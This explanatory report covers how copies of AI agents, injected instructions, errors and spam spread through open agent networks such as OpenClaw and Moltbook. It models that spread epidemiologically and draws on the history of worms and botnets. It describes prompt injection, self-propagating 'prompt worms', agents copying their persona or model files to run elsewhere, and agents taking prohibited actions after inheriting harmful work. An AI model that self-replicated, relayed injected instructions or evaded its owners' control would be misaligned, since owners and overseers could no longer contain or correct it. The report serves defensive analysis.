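# Open networks of autonomous AI agents: how copies, spam and harmful behaviour spread between peers, and what can contain them

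## What is an open agent network, and what can spread through it?

An open agent network is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, files and software without a central operator deciding who may take part. The agents' owners need not know one another. An AI agent is a language model run by software that lets it take actions, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Open agent networks drew wide attention in early 2026, when OpenClaw, a free agent program, became popular and Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, opened alongside it. Agents on such a network can copy and forward what they receive, so a mistake or an attack that enters at one point can reach agents whose owners have no connection with its source.

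### The parts of an agent

The model reads and produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns its output into actions and feeds the results back as text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop: the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The study counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. It uses "harness" only for the program that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, but here "harness" covers both.

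An agent needs a separate memory component because the model retains nothing between sessions. The harness saves notes in files and loads them into the model's context when the next session starts.

OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, is a useful example. It runs on the owner's computer. The owner chooses which company's model it uses and talks to it through ordinary messaging apps. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists its five components: a gateway for messages, the model's reasoning, skills, memory, and a scheduler called the heartbeat. A skill is a small package of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability.

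A handful of plain text files distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* describes one file for operating instructions, another for persona and tone, and others for the owner's preferences, long-term memory and a daily log. The harness loads the instructions and the persona at the start of every session. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay about agents that copy themselves, puts the defining files at roughly 50 kilobytes, about the length of a long magazine article.

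Agents can also edit these files. In *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Bau Lab researchers at Northeastern University report that their agents installed their own email software and then wrote down the procedure so that they would still have it after a restart. Text that an agent reads or writes today can therefore steer it tomorrow, and anything harmful that gets into the files keeps affecting the agent after the message that brought it is gone.

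### What "peer-to-peer" and "permissionless" mean

In a peer-to-peer network, members' computers carry the traffic themselves. BitTorrent users, for example, send pieces of a file directly to each other, so no company's server has to hold it. A permissionless network is one that anyone can join without approval. Email is close to permissionless because anyone can set up a mail server and write to any address, though large providers can refuse mail from senders they distrust. It is not strictly peer-to-peer, since servers pass the messages along.

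Networks often have one of these properties without the other. A bank could link its own agents peer-to-peer and admit nobody else, while a website can let anyone join and still have one owner who can close it overnight. Containment depends in practice on whether anyone can expel a member or shut down the whole network.

### Real systems, from closed to open

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that any two of their agents share. At the closed end, one organisation governs every agent; in the middle, several organisations accept a shared framework; and at the open end, there is no central authority. Most business use is near the closed end. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connect agents to each other on purpose, except in coding tools that hand parts of a job to worker agents. Agents inside a company may still interact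 by accident, through a shared document or calendar.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different makers work together. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and another agent reads the card and hands over a task. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, version 1.0 dates from 12 March 2026, and on 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. The project's own announcement, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), describes "peer-to-peer collaboration" and reports backing from more than 150 organisations, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counted only 5 users among 22 AI firms. Agent2Agent is a standard, comparable to the format of an email, and does not determine who may join a network, so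 one company can restrict its agents to contracted partners while another lets its agents answer strangers.

Moltbook looks much more open. Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style site where agents post, comment and vote, and humans are supposed only to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. An owner claims an agent through an X account, and the agent's scheduler then brings it back to read and reply, roughly every four hours according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). Registrations passed 770,000 in about a week, though most of those accounts were inactive, and observers still dispute how much of the posting was the agents' own. Meta bought the site on 10 March 2026 and brought Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into its AI research division (Sriram, 2026, *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook*).

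Moltbook appears permissionless, but one company owns the server and sets the rules. Within days of the launch, after a flaw had exposed the database, the operators took the site offline and reset every agent's access key. The central database was a weakness, but central control also let the operators make this repair. Email has no operator who could do the same across the whole network.

OpenClaw itself is different because it is free software that runs on people's own machines, with no central server between owner and agent, so nobody approves an installation and nobody can recall one. The operators of its skill marketplace, ClawHub, have some control. Anyone with an account more than a week old on the code-hosting site GitHub can publish there, but the operators can remove what they find. *Governance by Design* reports 10,700 skills published in total and about 3,500 still live in March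 2026, after a clean-up. *ASTELD* (2026) reports more than 40,000 entries by April. Either the two counts measure different things or the marketplace grew very quickly.

Some projects try to remove the owner altogether. In *Clawstr*, Gleason objects to Moltbook's "gatekeeping" and presents a rival network. On Clawstr, an agent generates its own cryptographic key, which serves as its identity, and posts through independent servers called relays. If one relay rejects a post, the agent can try another. Clawstr is therefore fully permissionless, but because it depends on relays it is not strictly peer-to-peer. OpenMolt's *Peer-to-peer Agent Protocol* advertises a more decentralised design, a mesh in which agents find each other by ability and exchange work with no central server. The forum 1F916 has "no login, no account", according to its front page as quoted by Rheingold (2026), but it sits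 at a single web address, and whoever controls that address can close it.

The most extreme case is a runtime that promises hosting with no gatekeeper. A runtime is software that runs containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run on another machine. Moltbunker advertised a runtime that would let agents deploy and replicate containers across a decentralised network "without centralized gatekeepers". If it worked, a capable agent could arrange to run on machines that no particular person controls. *Personality Self-Replicators*, which drew attention to the project, said it was probably a cryptocurrency scam that would never materialise, and a reader who looked into it found no working demonstration. The essay still considered it plausible that a working equivalent would exist within about a year. Moltbunker's advertising suggests that somebody thought the idea would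 sell, but it is little evidence that such hosting exists.

### One harmless bundle, three agents

A shared container here means any bundle that agents can copy, forward and act on, which is broader than the term's meaning in software. It may be a packaged program, a skill, a document or a memory file. For example, a hypothetical skill that turns a town's bus timetable into calendar entries might consist of a page of plain English instructions and a short script.

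The first agent works for a school secretary. It finds the skill in a public directory, copies it and runs it. The script leaves out the holiday service, so the agent adds a line about holidays to the instructions. It then notes in its memory file that the skill is useful and posts the amended bundle on a forum. A second agent, run by a cycling club, starts on schedule, reads the forum and downloads the bundle. It uses the skill and forwards the bundle, with a summary, to a third agent at a hotel. The hotel's agent has never dealt with the directory or the school. It installs the bundle because it regularly exchanges messages with the club's agent, and from then on it emails bus times to the guests every morning.

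Nobody approved any of these steps, and nothing went wrong. But an error or an instruction could have entered at several points:

- The original author could have put something harmful in the instructions or the script, or added it in a later update.
- The school's agent could have got the holiday times wrong, and both later agents would have inherited the mistake.
- The forum post stood among other people's text, which the second agent read along with it.
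- The cycling club's summary could have dropped a warning, or carried along an instruction buried in the original.
- The script takes its timetable from a website, and the owner of that website can change the contents at any time.
- The note in the first agent's memory file would still point to the skill after the directory had deleted it.

The common cause is that a language model receives both its owner's orders and a stranger's document as text. It may wrongly treat part of the document as an order, which security researchers call prompt injection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that once one agent's output becomes the next one's input, an attacker who controls one agent can reach the others by persuading them as well as by breaking into their software, and that the two routes need different controls.

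Agents also write a growing share of the tools available to other agents. The UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Reid and colleagues, found that the share of servers offering tools to agents that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

### Four things that spread

An agent can multiply by weight copying, in which it copies its model to another machine and runs it there, or by persona copying, in which it copies only the small files that define it and calls a model hosted elsewhere. Either way, spread should be measured by the number of running copies, each of which needs computing power that somebody pays for or gives away.

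Instructions and packages, like the timetable skill, spread without creating new agents. A harmful one changes what some existing agents do. An injected instruction that also makes each agent it reaches pass it on is a prompt worm.

Conduct and errors can spread without an attacker. One agent relies on a fact that another invented, or agents pick up a habit that is common around them. Reid and colleagues list hallucinated facts and buggy tools alongside poisoned data and injected prompts as starting points, because all of them can travel along the same paths. Such errors can be harder to remove than a malicious package, since there may be no foreign file to find and delete.

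Another problem is unwanted volume, which includes spam, floods of requests, and Sybil identities (false accounts that one party runs to look like many). The quantity uses up computing time and buries useful messages, even if no single message changes a recipient's behaviour. Bau Lab's agents encountered serious spam on Moltbook, where the usual tests for keeping bots out are of little use because the legitimate members are bots.

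Real incidents can combine these. For example, a skill that makes its host advertise it is both a package and a source of spam. Each still needs its own remedy, because deleting a package does not close spam accounts, and closing accounts does not correct an error that agents have already saved to memory.

### Why free entry, automatic action and similar models matter

No one has to vouch for a newcomer to an open network, so a new copy of an agent can join without approval, and a publisher or spammer banned from one site can come back under another name. It is also impossible to reliably exclude agents that set a bad example. A good record gives limited protection because an adversary can behave well until it has more to gain by misbehaving. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat every unknown counterparty as potentially hostile.

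Agents that act automatically can spread something harmful before a person notices. Someone who receives an odd email attachment has to decide to open it. According to the Bau Lab, an OpenClaw agent wakes about every half hour and can read, install and reply before its owner has looked at anything. Copies can start, packages can install, errors can enter memory and replies can multiply at the speed of software. How much damage one step does depends on the agent's permissions. OpenClaw's developers warn that the agent's tools can reach files outside its working folder unless the owner switches on isolation.

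When agents run on similar models, a weakness in one is likely to be shared by the others. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents answered 50 questions in a prediction market. The errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68. By a standard formula, N agents whose errors have an average correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, so ten agents on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4. Together the ten scored 67.6%, no better than the 70.2% of one agent working alone. Mixing models helped only somewhat. The correlation across different models was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better models will not by themselves make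 errors more varied.

Those figures concern wrong answers, and agents that give the same wrong answers may not fall for the same hostile text. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models share exploitable weaknesses, and warns that large models can pass theirs on to smaller models trained from them. Where models are similar, the similarity affects all four kinds of spread. Copied persona files will work much the same on each new host, and an instruction that succeeds against one agent will probably succeed against many. Agents that make the same mistake are less able to correct each other, and a message that draws a reply from one may draw replies from thousands. Agents can also share weaknesses through a common harness. OpenClaw's users run different models, but a flaw in OpenClaw's own code is present on all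 their machines until they update it.

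## What decides whether something spreads or dies out?

Whether something spreads through a network depends mainly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. A case may be an agent that has accepted a harmful instruction, installed a bad package or repeated a false claim. If R is above 1, each round of cases is larger than the one before, while if it is below 1, the rounds shrink until the spread stops.

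The idea comes from the study of disease. In 1991 Kephart and White, two IBM researchers, applied it to computer viruses. According to the survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), they modelled the computers as a random network with one-way links.

### Counting new cases

The standard model, SIR, puts every member of a network in one of three states. Susceptible members can catch the infection, infected members pass it on, and recovered members no longer have it and cannot catch it again. In a variant called SIS, members become susceptible again after recovery. SIS suits an agent whose owner deletes a bad instruction but does not fix the weakness that let it in.

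Suppose an infected agent contacts 20 others before its owner cleans it, and each accepts with probability 0.1. Then R = 20 × 0.1 = 2. One case leads on average to two, then four, and the tenth round has about a thousand. Growth slows when many of the agents contacted have already had the infection. *Bounds on $R_0$ and final epidemic size* (2026) gives the standard equation for τ, the share of members that a large SIR outbreak eventually reaches:

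1 − τ = e^(−Rτ)

The left side is the share that escapes. The right side is the chance that an agent never receives a successful contact from any of the others. For R = 2, the solution is about 80%. In this example, about 18% of single introductions still die out early because the first few infected agents happen to pass nothing on.

If 60% of agents refuse the instruction, only 8 of the 20 contacts can accept it, and R falls to 0.8. One case then leads to about five in total, including itself, before the outbreak ends. Growth stops once the protected share of agents exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the value before any agents are protected. That threshold is half of all agents when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5.

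Kephart and White's later paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), examined incidents in a large, stable population of PCs. Only a small fraction of known viruses appeared there, partly because many had an R below 1. Those that did spread grew more slowly than the simple model predicts, and the paper's explanation is that people exchanged software mostly within local groups. Spread should be slower for the same reason among agents that deal with the same few partners.

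### Why hubs matter

The calculation so far gives every agent the same number of contacts. In many real networks, most members have few contacts, while a few members, called hubs, have many. Physicists call a network scale-free when the number of contacts per member follows a power law, which means that no number of contacts is typical.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used scale-free networks to explain a pattern in the records of 814 computer viruses. Virus strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months while infecting very few machines, even though antivirus software usually appeared within days or weeks of the first report. An ordinary SIS model could produce that pattern only if nearly every virus happened to have an R just above 1. In a large scale-free network, they found no threshold, so even a weakly infectious virus could persist,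 although at a very low level.

A small example shows how this happens. Let k be an agent's number of contacts and p the probability that an infection crosses a given link before the infected agent recovers. An SIR outbreak can grow when p exceeds

mean(k) / (mean(k²) − mean(k))

The formula follows from counting links. A randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to an agent with many links, so the agents an infection reaches have more links than average. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* sets out the underlying model, in which infection travels only along links. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that the threshold is exact for networks without loops.

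Suppose 90% of agents have 5 contacts and 10% have 100. If k is an agent's number of contacts, the average of k is 14.5, but the average of k² is 1,022.5. The agents with 100 contacts account for 1,000 of that 1,022.5.

| Network | Value of p above which an outbreak can grow |
|---|---|
| Every agent has 14.5 contacts | 7.4% |
| 90% have 5 contacts, 10% have 100 | 1.4% |
| The same, with a random 10% of agents protected | 1.6% |
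| The same, with the hubs protected | 81% |

Protecting the hubs works because 69% of all link ends belong to them. An ordinary agent that catches the infection from another ordinary agent has four other contacts, of which on average only 1.24 are unprotected. To keep spreading, the infection must cross about 81% of such links (1 / 1.24). If p is 10%, stopping an outbreak would require protecting about 86% of agents chosen at random, but only the 10% of agents that are hubs.

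*Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani) found the same contrast in simulations. In a network where members had similar numbers of contacts, protecting 38.5% of them at random ended the infection, close to the 36% predicted by the formula 1 − 1/R. In a scale-free network, random protection failed unless it covered practically everyone, but protecting the best-connected members, about 16% of the network, was enough.

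Defenders can find hubs without a full map of the network. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks*, a survey, describes "acquaintance immunization", which picks members at random and protects one of each member's contacts. In the example above, a random contact is a hub 69% of the time. Free entry makes protecting the network harder, because newcomers keep arriving unprotected. The survey also cites a finding by Hayashi and colleagues that controlling an infection in a steadily growing network requires limiting the growth.

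Moltbook has strong hubs. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days and reports that the top 1% account for 29% of engagement and 46% of betweenness, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that highly connected agents mostly interact with less connected ones.

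Like any finite network, Moltbook has some threshold. The case against one is also weakened by *MoltGraph*, which finds that a pure power law fits the data poorly. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, by Eguíluz and Klemm, shows that a threshold returns when a member's contacts are closely linked to one another, as they are in Moltbook's dense local neighbourhoods.

Lloyd, quoted in eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, pointed out that the 2001 result assumes a cured machine can catch the virus again. But *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports that the threshold also vanishes in scale-free networks under SIR, where recovered members stay immune, so the importance of hubs does not depend on that assumption.

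### Estimates for language-model agents

Several 2026 papers apply these models to language-model agents. The most direct measurement comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulated groups of 30 agents that never messaged each other but read and wrote documents their users shared. Among agents infected in the first 15 steps, R ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the language model. It later fell below 1 for every language model as uninfected agents became scarce. The early estimates are rough because each is based on 19 to 30 infections, and one agent that infected 19 others raised the highest estimate.

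In these simulations, more than half of the infected agents infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The equation for final size predicts that an R of 1.6 leads to about 64% of agents eventually being reached, but in the two models with roughly that value, 90 to 100% were. One likely reason is that the agents did not recover. Their memories kept the instruction with no measurable loss, and infected documents stayed in circulation. Each run also started with three infected documents among only 30 agents.

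*AgentWorm* (2026) projects a much larger outbreak, in a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents that each contact five peers per cycle. It uses acceptance rates from laboratory tests, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 depending on the model. The paper reports an "R0" of 2.0 to 4.2, but that figure counts the new cases each infected agent causes in one cycle. Its figure for a whole infection is 21 to 32 if owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. At that clean-up rate, 95 to 97% of agents end up infected at any one time. If owners clean half of the infected agents every cycle, 37 to 58% do. The projection assumes that all agents have equally many contacts and that laboratory acceptance rates hold for every contact, so it is better read as a warning about slow clean-up than as a forecast.

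Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured acceptance but not R in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. Agents on four model services took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of runs on ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95% of runs when they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work. If every agent that acted on such work also passed it on, then at the 40% rate an infected agent would have to hand its work to more than 2.5 others, on average, for R to exceed 1. The experiment did not test whether agents pass the work on. Still, the gap between the two conditions means that a low failure rate in agents working alone is weak evidence of how they behave once they receive another agent's harmful work.

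The number of contacts has a more predictable effect. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave one of six grok-4.3 agents a false claim and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average rose from 0.67 with two contacts to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. One third of the exposed agents accepted the claim in each case, because the model followed a rule about source reliability that the experimenters had supplied. The test therefore confirms that R rises in proportion to the number of contacts when the acceptance rate is constant, but it doesn't show how easily agents believe false claims in practice.

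Niu and colleagues also prove that extra contacts leave R unchanged if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among them. Agents that broadcast the same post to everyone do not meet this condition. Cutting links also leaves agents with fewer peers to check their answers. In the paper's mathematical model, 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time need at least 16 contacts each to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. If agents are gullible enough, no network in that model is both accurate and safe from spreading errors.

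Field data are weaker. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) analysed 370,737 Moltbook posts from the site's first 12 days and estimated an R of 1.26 to 3.53 for mentions of various capabilities. The formula gives a value above 1 for anything that at least one agent mentions, so these estimates cannot show that a topic was spreading. A more informative test shuffled the times of the posts. It found that mentions of harmless capabilities, and of those with both good and bad uses, clustered in time, as they would if agents were picking them up from each other, but mentions of risky capabilities, such as exploits, did not. Neither result shows that an agent acquired a capability by reading about it.

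### Where agents depart from the model

A single acceptance probability leaves out a lot of variation. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 17 agents read an infected document without accepting its instruction, and 15 of them ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. One agent read six infected versions and resisted every time, which suggests that repeated attempts on the same agent are not independent. The way a request is presented also matters. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-flash carried out 40% of harmful requests when asked directly, and 85% when the same action was presented as unfinished work.

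A biological virus usually copies itself accurately, but agents summarise and reword what they pass on. *AgentWorm* reports that an instruction survived each hop with probability 0.74 when agents restated it themselves and 0.96 when it travelled in an unchanged skill file. At those rates, 22% and 82% of instructions respectively would survive five hops. Omission may matter more than poor paraphrase. When assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had to reproduce an instruction from memory, they left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two, though the later figures come from few documents. The copies that remained were mostly word for word. R can therefore fall along a chain even when every agent is equally susceptible.

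R also doesn't measure speed, which for agents depends on their schedules. At R = 2, ten rounds take five hours if agents act every half hour and 40 hours if they act every four hours. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the typical gap between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was about the same for every model, because the simulation's timetable determined it. Documents also keep infecting agents after their author has stopped. One that an agent wrote at step 5 infected 14 others over the next 41 steps, so cleaning the author would not have ended the document's influence.

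Some behaviour may spread only after network members see several examples of it. In complex contagion, a member changes only when a large enough share of its contacts already has. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) explains that R alone does not then determine whether the behaviour spreads. The little evidence on agents suggests that they may not need such a threshold. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted an SIS model to alarm spreading through a simulated evacuation and found no sign that a critical mass was necessary, though alarm in an emergency may spread more easily than a habit or a norm.

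### When everyone runs the same model

The epidemic model treats each agent's decision as independent, but agents that run on the same language model share weaknesses. These shared weaknesses change how likely something is to spread, even if the average acceptance rate stays the same.

In the earlier example of 20 contacts and 10% acceptance, every message has an R of 2 if agents decide independently. If all agents instead run one model and always decide alike, 10% of messages fool everyone and the rest fool no one. The average R is still 2, but the messages that work have an R of 20, enough to reach practically the whole network. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated messages then has an 88% chance that at least one will work. Real agents fall between these extremes, because their instructions and memories differ and a model's output varies from run to run.

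Using a mix of models can limit how many agents an outbreak reaches more easily than it can prevent the outbreak. If two equally common models have unrelated weaknesses, a message that fools only one of them can reach at most half the agents, but its R is still 10. Bringing R below 1 through variety alone would take more than 20 such models. Real models share some weaknesses, so the benefit would be smaller.

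A shared model can also make repair faster, because a company that hosts a model can correct a weakness for all its users at once. Owners who run their own copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, each have to install the correction themselves.

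## What happened when worms and botnets had no centre?

Worms and botnets have spread without central control since 1988, so their history is the best evidence of how such outbreaks end. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. A botnet is a set of compromised machines under common control, and some botnets have no central server that police could seize.

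### The Morris worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm to show how weak network security was. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) explains that the worm could infect only two makes of machine running versions of Berkeley Unix, an operating system common in universities. His later paper, *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), cites estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 affected machines, or 5 to 10% of the network. The anniversary article *The Morris Worm* reports that the worm reached the upper figure within 24 hours.

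Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed, so he made it check whether a machine already had a copy. He also feared that administrators would defeat the check by setting their machines to always answer yes. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he therefore made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine answered yes. He underestimated how often copies would query the same machine, and they piled up until machines slowed to a halt or crashed. This mistake explains the damage better than it explains how far the worm spread, since a worm that avoided duplicates could have infected the same machines without overloading them.

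Programmers at Berkeley had a partial fix by 5 a.m. the next day, but sites that had disconnected to protect themselves could not receive it. At 3:34 a.m. a friend of Morris's at Harvard had posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but the message took well over 24 hours to get through. Spafford and the court blame the overloaded network for the delay. *A Tour of the Worm* attributes it more specifically to administrators shutting down the gateway that held the message, in order to fight the worm.

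The first patch closed only one of the worm's ways in, and patched machines at Purdue University caught it again that afternoon. People at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere had known about this gap for more than 12 hours without announcing it. A fuller set of patches went out that evening, but the files arrived corrupted and many sites had to wait another day. Switching a machine off removed the worm, but an unpatched machine could catch it again after restarting.

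The network did have a few central points. The US Defense Communications Agency cut the mail links between the military and research networks for almost a day. The clean-up cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, looked for victims by trying random internet addresses. Its first version barely spread because a programming error made every copy try the same addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and claffy in *Code-Red*. At the peak, the measurement group CAIDA counted more than 2,000 new infections a minute. *Code-Red* puts the cost, including later strains, at more than $2.6 billion.

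Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple equation to the outbreak:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. By the evening of 19 July the worm had found nearly all the servers it would find. It stopped at midnight because its author had programmed it to.

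But some infected machines had inaccurate clocks and kept the worm alive until 1 August, when its program allowed it to spread again. K fell from about 1.8 in July to about 0.7 in August. Staniford and colleagues infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between the outbreaks. The repairs slowed the second outbreak, but enough servers were still vulnerable to keep the spread above its threshold. Code Red then returned every month.

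Slammer spread far faster than Code Red. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had existed since the previous July. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

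Code Red spread more slowly than Slammer because it had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Within three minutes, infected machines were trying a combined 55 million addresses a second, and this traffic filled the available bandwidth and slowed Slammer's growth. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, fewer than Code Red, because fewer machines ran the software it exploited. The worm carried no destructive code, but the traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

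Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the Slammer worm's packets. These were easy to block because every copy looked alike and used a port that carried little other important traffic. Moore and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the blocking only reduced the worm's traffic and did not limit the number of infections, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected. If Slammer had used the same port as ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

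### Worms that follow the neighbour list

A worm that picks addresses at random wastes effort on unused ones, and its many failed connections alert defenders. A worm in a file-sharing network could avoid both problems, because each computer already keeps a list of others running the same software. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues argue in *A First Look at Peer-to-Peer Worms* (2005) that such a worm would spread faster than a random one and look like normal traffic.

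In November 2001, Staniford and colleagues recorded traffic from KaZaA, a popular file-sharing program, at one university. In a month, 5,800 campus computers exchanged data with 9 million outside addresses. An attacker who controlled those computers might have reached about 9 million others, but only if a single flaw affected nearly all copies of the software.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a defence in which a small share of computers, called guardians, run slow but thorough detection software and cannot be infected. When the worm reaches a guardian, the guardian sends an alert along the same links at the same speed, and a computer becomes immune if the alert arrives before the worm. A computer is therefore infected only if no guardian lies on the shortest path to it from the worm's starting point. If 5% of computers are guardians, the worm has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of getting through five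 steps, but only a 36% chance of getting through twenty.

Hubs weaken this defence because they shorten the paths between computers. In simulated networks of 40,000 computers, the design with highly connected "super nodes" had the most infections. Placing guardians preferentially at those nodes helped, as the threshold model would predict. The defence also did worse when the worm started from many computers at once. These results assume that the network is fixed and that alerts always travel as fast as the worm.

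An attacker could also send false alerts to scare users into shutting down healthy software. The proposed solution is to include proof of the flaw in each alert, which every computer can check for itself. Guardians then don't need to be trusted, so anyone can become one.

*Verme*, a 2007 paper by Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues, instead proposes rearranging the neighbour lists so that computers with shared weaknesses form small islands, each linked only to computers of another type. A worm that infects one island then has no route to the next island of the same type. One computer that misreports its type can still collect addresses of vulnerable machines, so the design limits this attack but doesn't prevent it. It also works less well when one operating system dominates.

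Freitas and colleagues had seen no fast-spreading worm of this kind by 2007 and suggested that this might be luck. The harmful programs that circulated in file-sharing networks mostly needed a person to open a file. An agent that automatically installs what its contacts send doesn't need that step, so the absence of such outbreaks among KaZaA users is only weak evidence that agents would avoid them.

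### Botnets without a command server

In an ordinary botnet, infected machines receive commands from a central server, and defenders can cut them off by seizing it. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of neighbours and passes commands to them, so the operator only has to contact a few machines. Some of these botnets also use servers, for example to collect stolen passwords. Seizing those servers usually achieves little, because the machines can send each other the addresses of replacements.

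Storm made the design well known. It appeared in January 2007 and became the largest botnet on the internet within a year, according to van Ruitenbeek and Sanders (2008) in *Modeling Peer-to-Peer Botnets*. Its early version shared an existing file-sharing network with innocent users. Researchers could predict where its machines would look for commands, and those commands carried no digital signature to prove who had sent them, so anyone who understood the system could in principle have taken it over.

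Later operators learned from this and signed their commands. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: P2PWNED*, examined all eleven peer-to-peer botnets active in November 2012 and found that every one did so, which meant a defender could no longer simply order the machines to remove the malicious software. But the peer-to-peer design has two inherent weaknesses. Members have to cooperate with one another, and without a central authority they cannot verify who their neighbours are.

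The researchers used these weaknesses to measure the botnets. They first crawled each botnet by asking known members for their neighbour lists, then doing the same with the machines on those lists. Crawling misses many machines behind home routers and firewalls, because those machines can make outgoing connections but cannot receive incoming ones. So the researchers also inserted false members and counted the machines that contacted these false members in 24 hours. In Sality, crawling missed about 98% of the addresses.

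| Botnet | Addresses found by crawling | Addresses that contacted a false member | Result of attempts to replace neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 24,000 | 1,008,000 | Well-rated neighbours were very hard to remove |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 1,154,000 | 1,404,000 | Test machines' lists could be overwritten completely |
| Zeus | 64,000 | 193,000 | Only temporary, because of a backup channel |
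| Kelihos, version 3 | 15,000 | Not measured | Easy, since whole lists could be replaced at once |

These counts of internet addresses can overstate the number of machines, because many addresses change during a day. Zeus machines had permanent identifiers, and the false member recorded about 140,000 of them. Up to 25,000 new machines joined in a day, so a defender who cleaned a few thousand daily could have fallen behind.

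The last column concerns sinkholing, in which defenders replace a machine's real neighbours with computers they control, so the botnet's operator can no longer reach that machine. Defenders have to introduce the false neighbours, remove the real ones and block any backup channel. If any of these steps fails, the botnet can recover.

Sality resisted disruption because each machine rated its neighbours by how reliably they had responded. Rossow and colleagues could earn high ratings for their false members, but they found no way to displace the highly rated genuine neighbours of machines behind firewalls. Zeus blocked addresses that sent too many requests. A Zeus machine that received no update for a week also looked for a new neighbour list through a changing set of web domains. Lasting disruption of Zeus would therefore require help from the organisations that register domains.

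Technical strength does not fully explain how long these botnets survived. Sality had lasted five years by 2012, but ZeroAccess was also among the longest-lived, even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole. Taking down a botnet also required someone to study it, gather the resources and decide to act. The paper's tests did not go as far as full takedowns, so its conclusions about ZeroAccess and the third version of Kelihos are predictions.

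### Why takedowns often did not last

The Zeus botnet in that study, better known as GameOver Zeus, fell to the kind of combined operation Rossow and colleagues had said was necessary. In 2014 the FBI and foreign police forces redirected its machines to servers they controlled and blocked the backup domains. US prosecutors charged a Russian man, Evgeniy Bogachev, but never had him in custody.

Kelihos returned after two takedowns while its operators remained free. Rossow and colleagues describe it as the presumed successor of Waledac, itself the presumed successor of Storm. Researchers sinkholed the first version in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and a third followed with much the same design. The botnet lasted until April 2017, when Spanish police arrested its operator, Pyotr Levashov, and US authorities redirected the infected machines.

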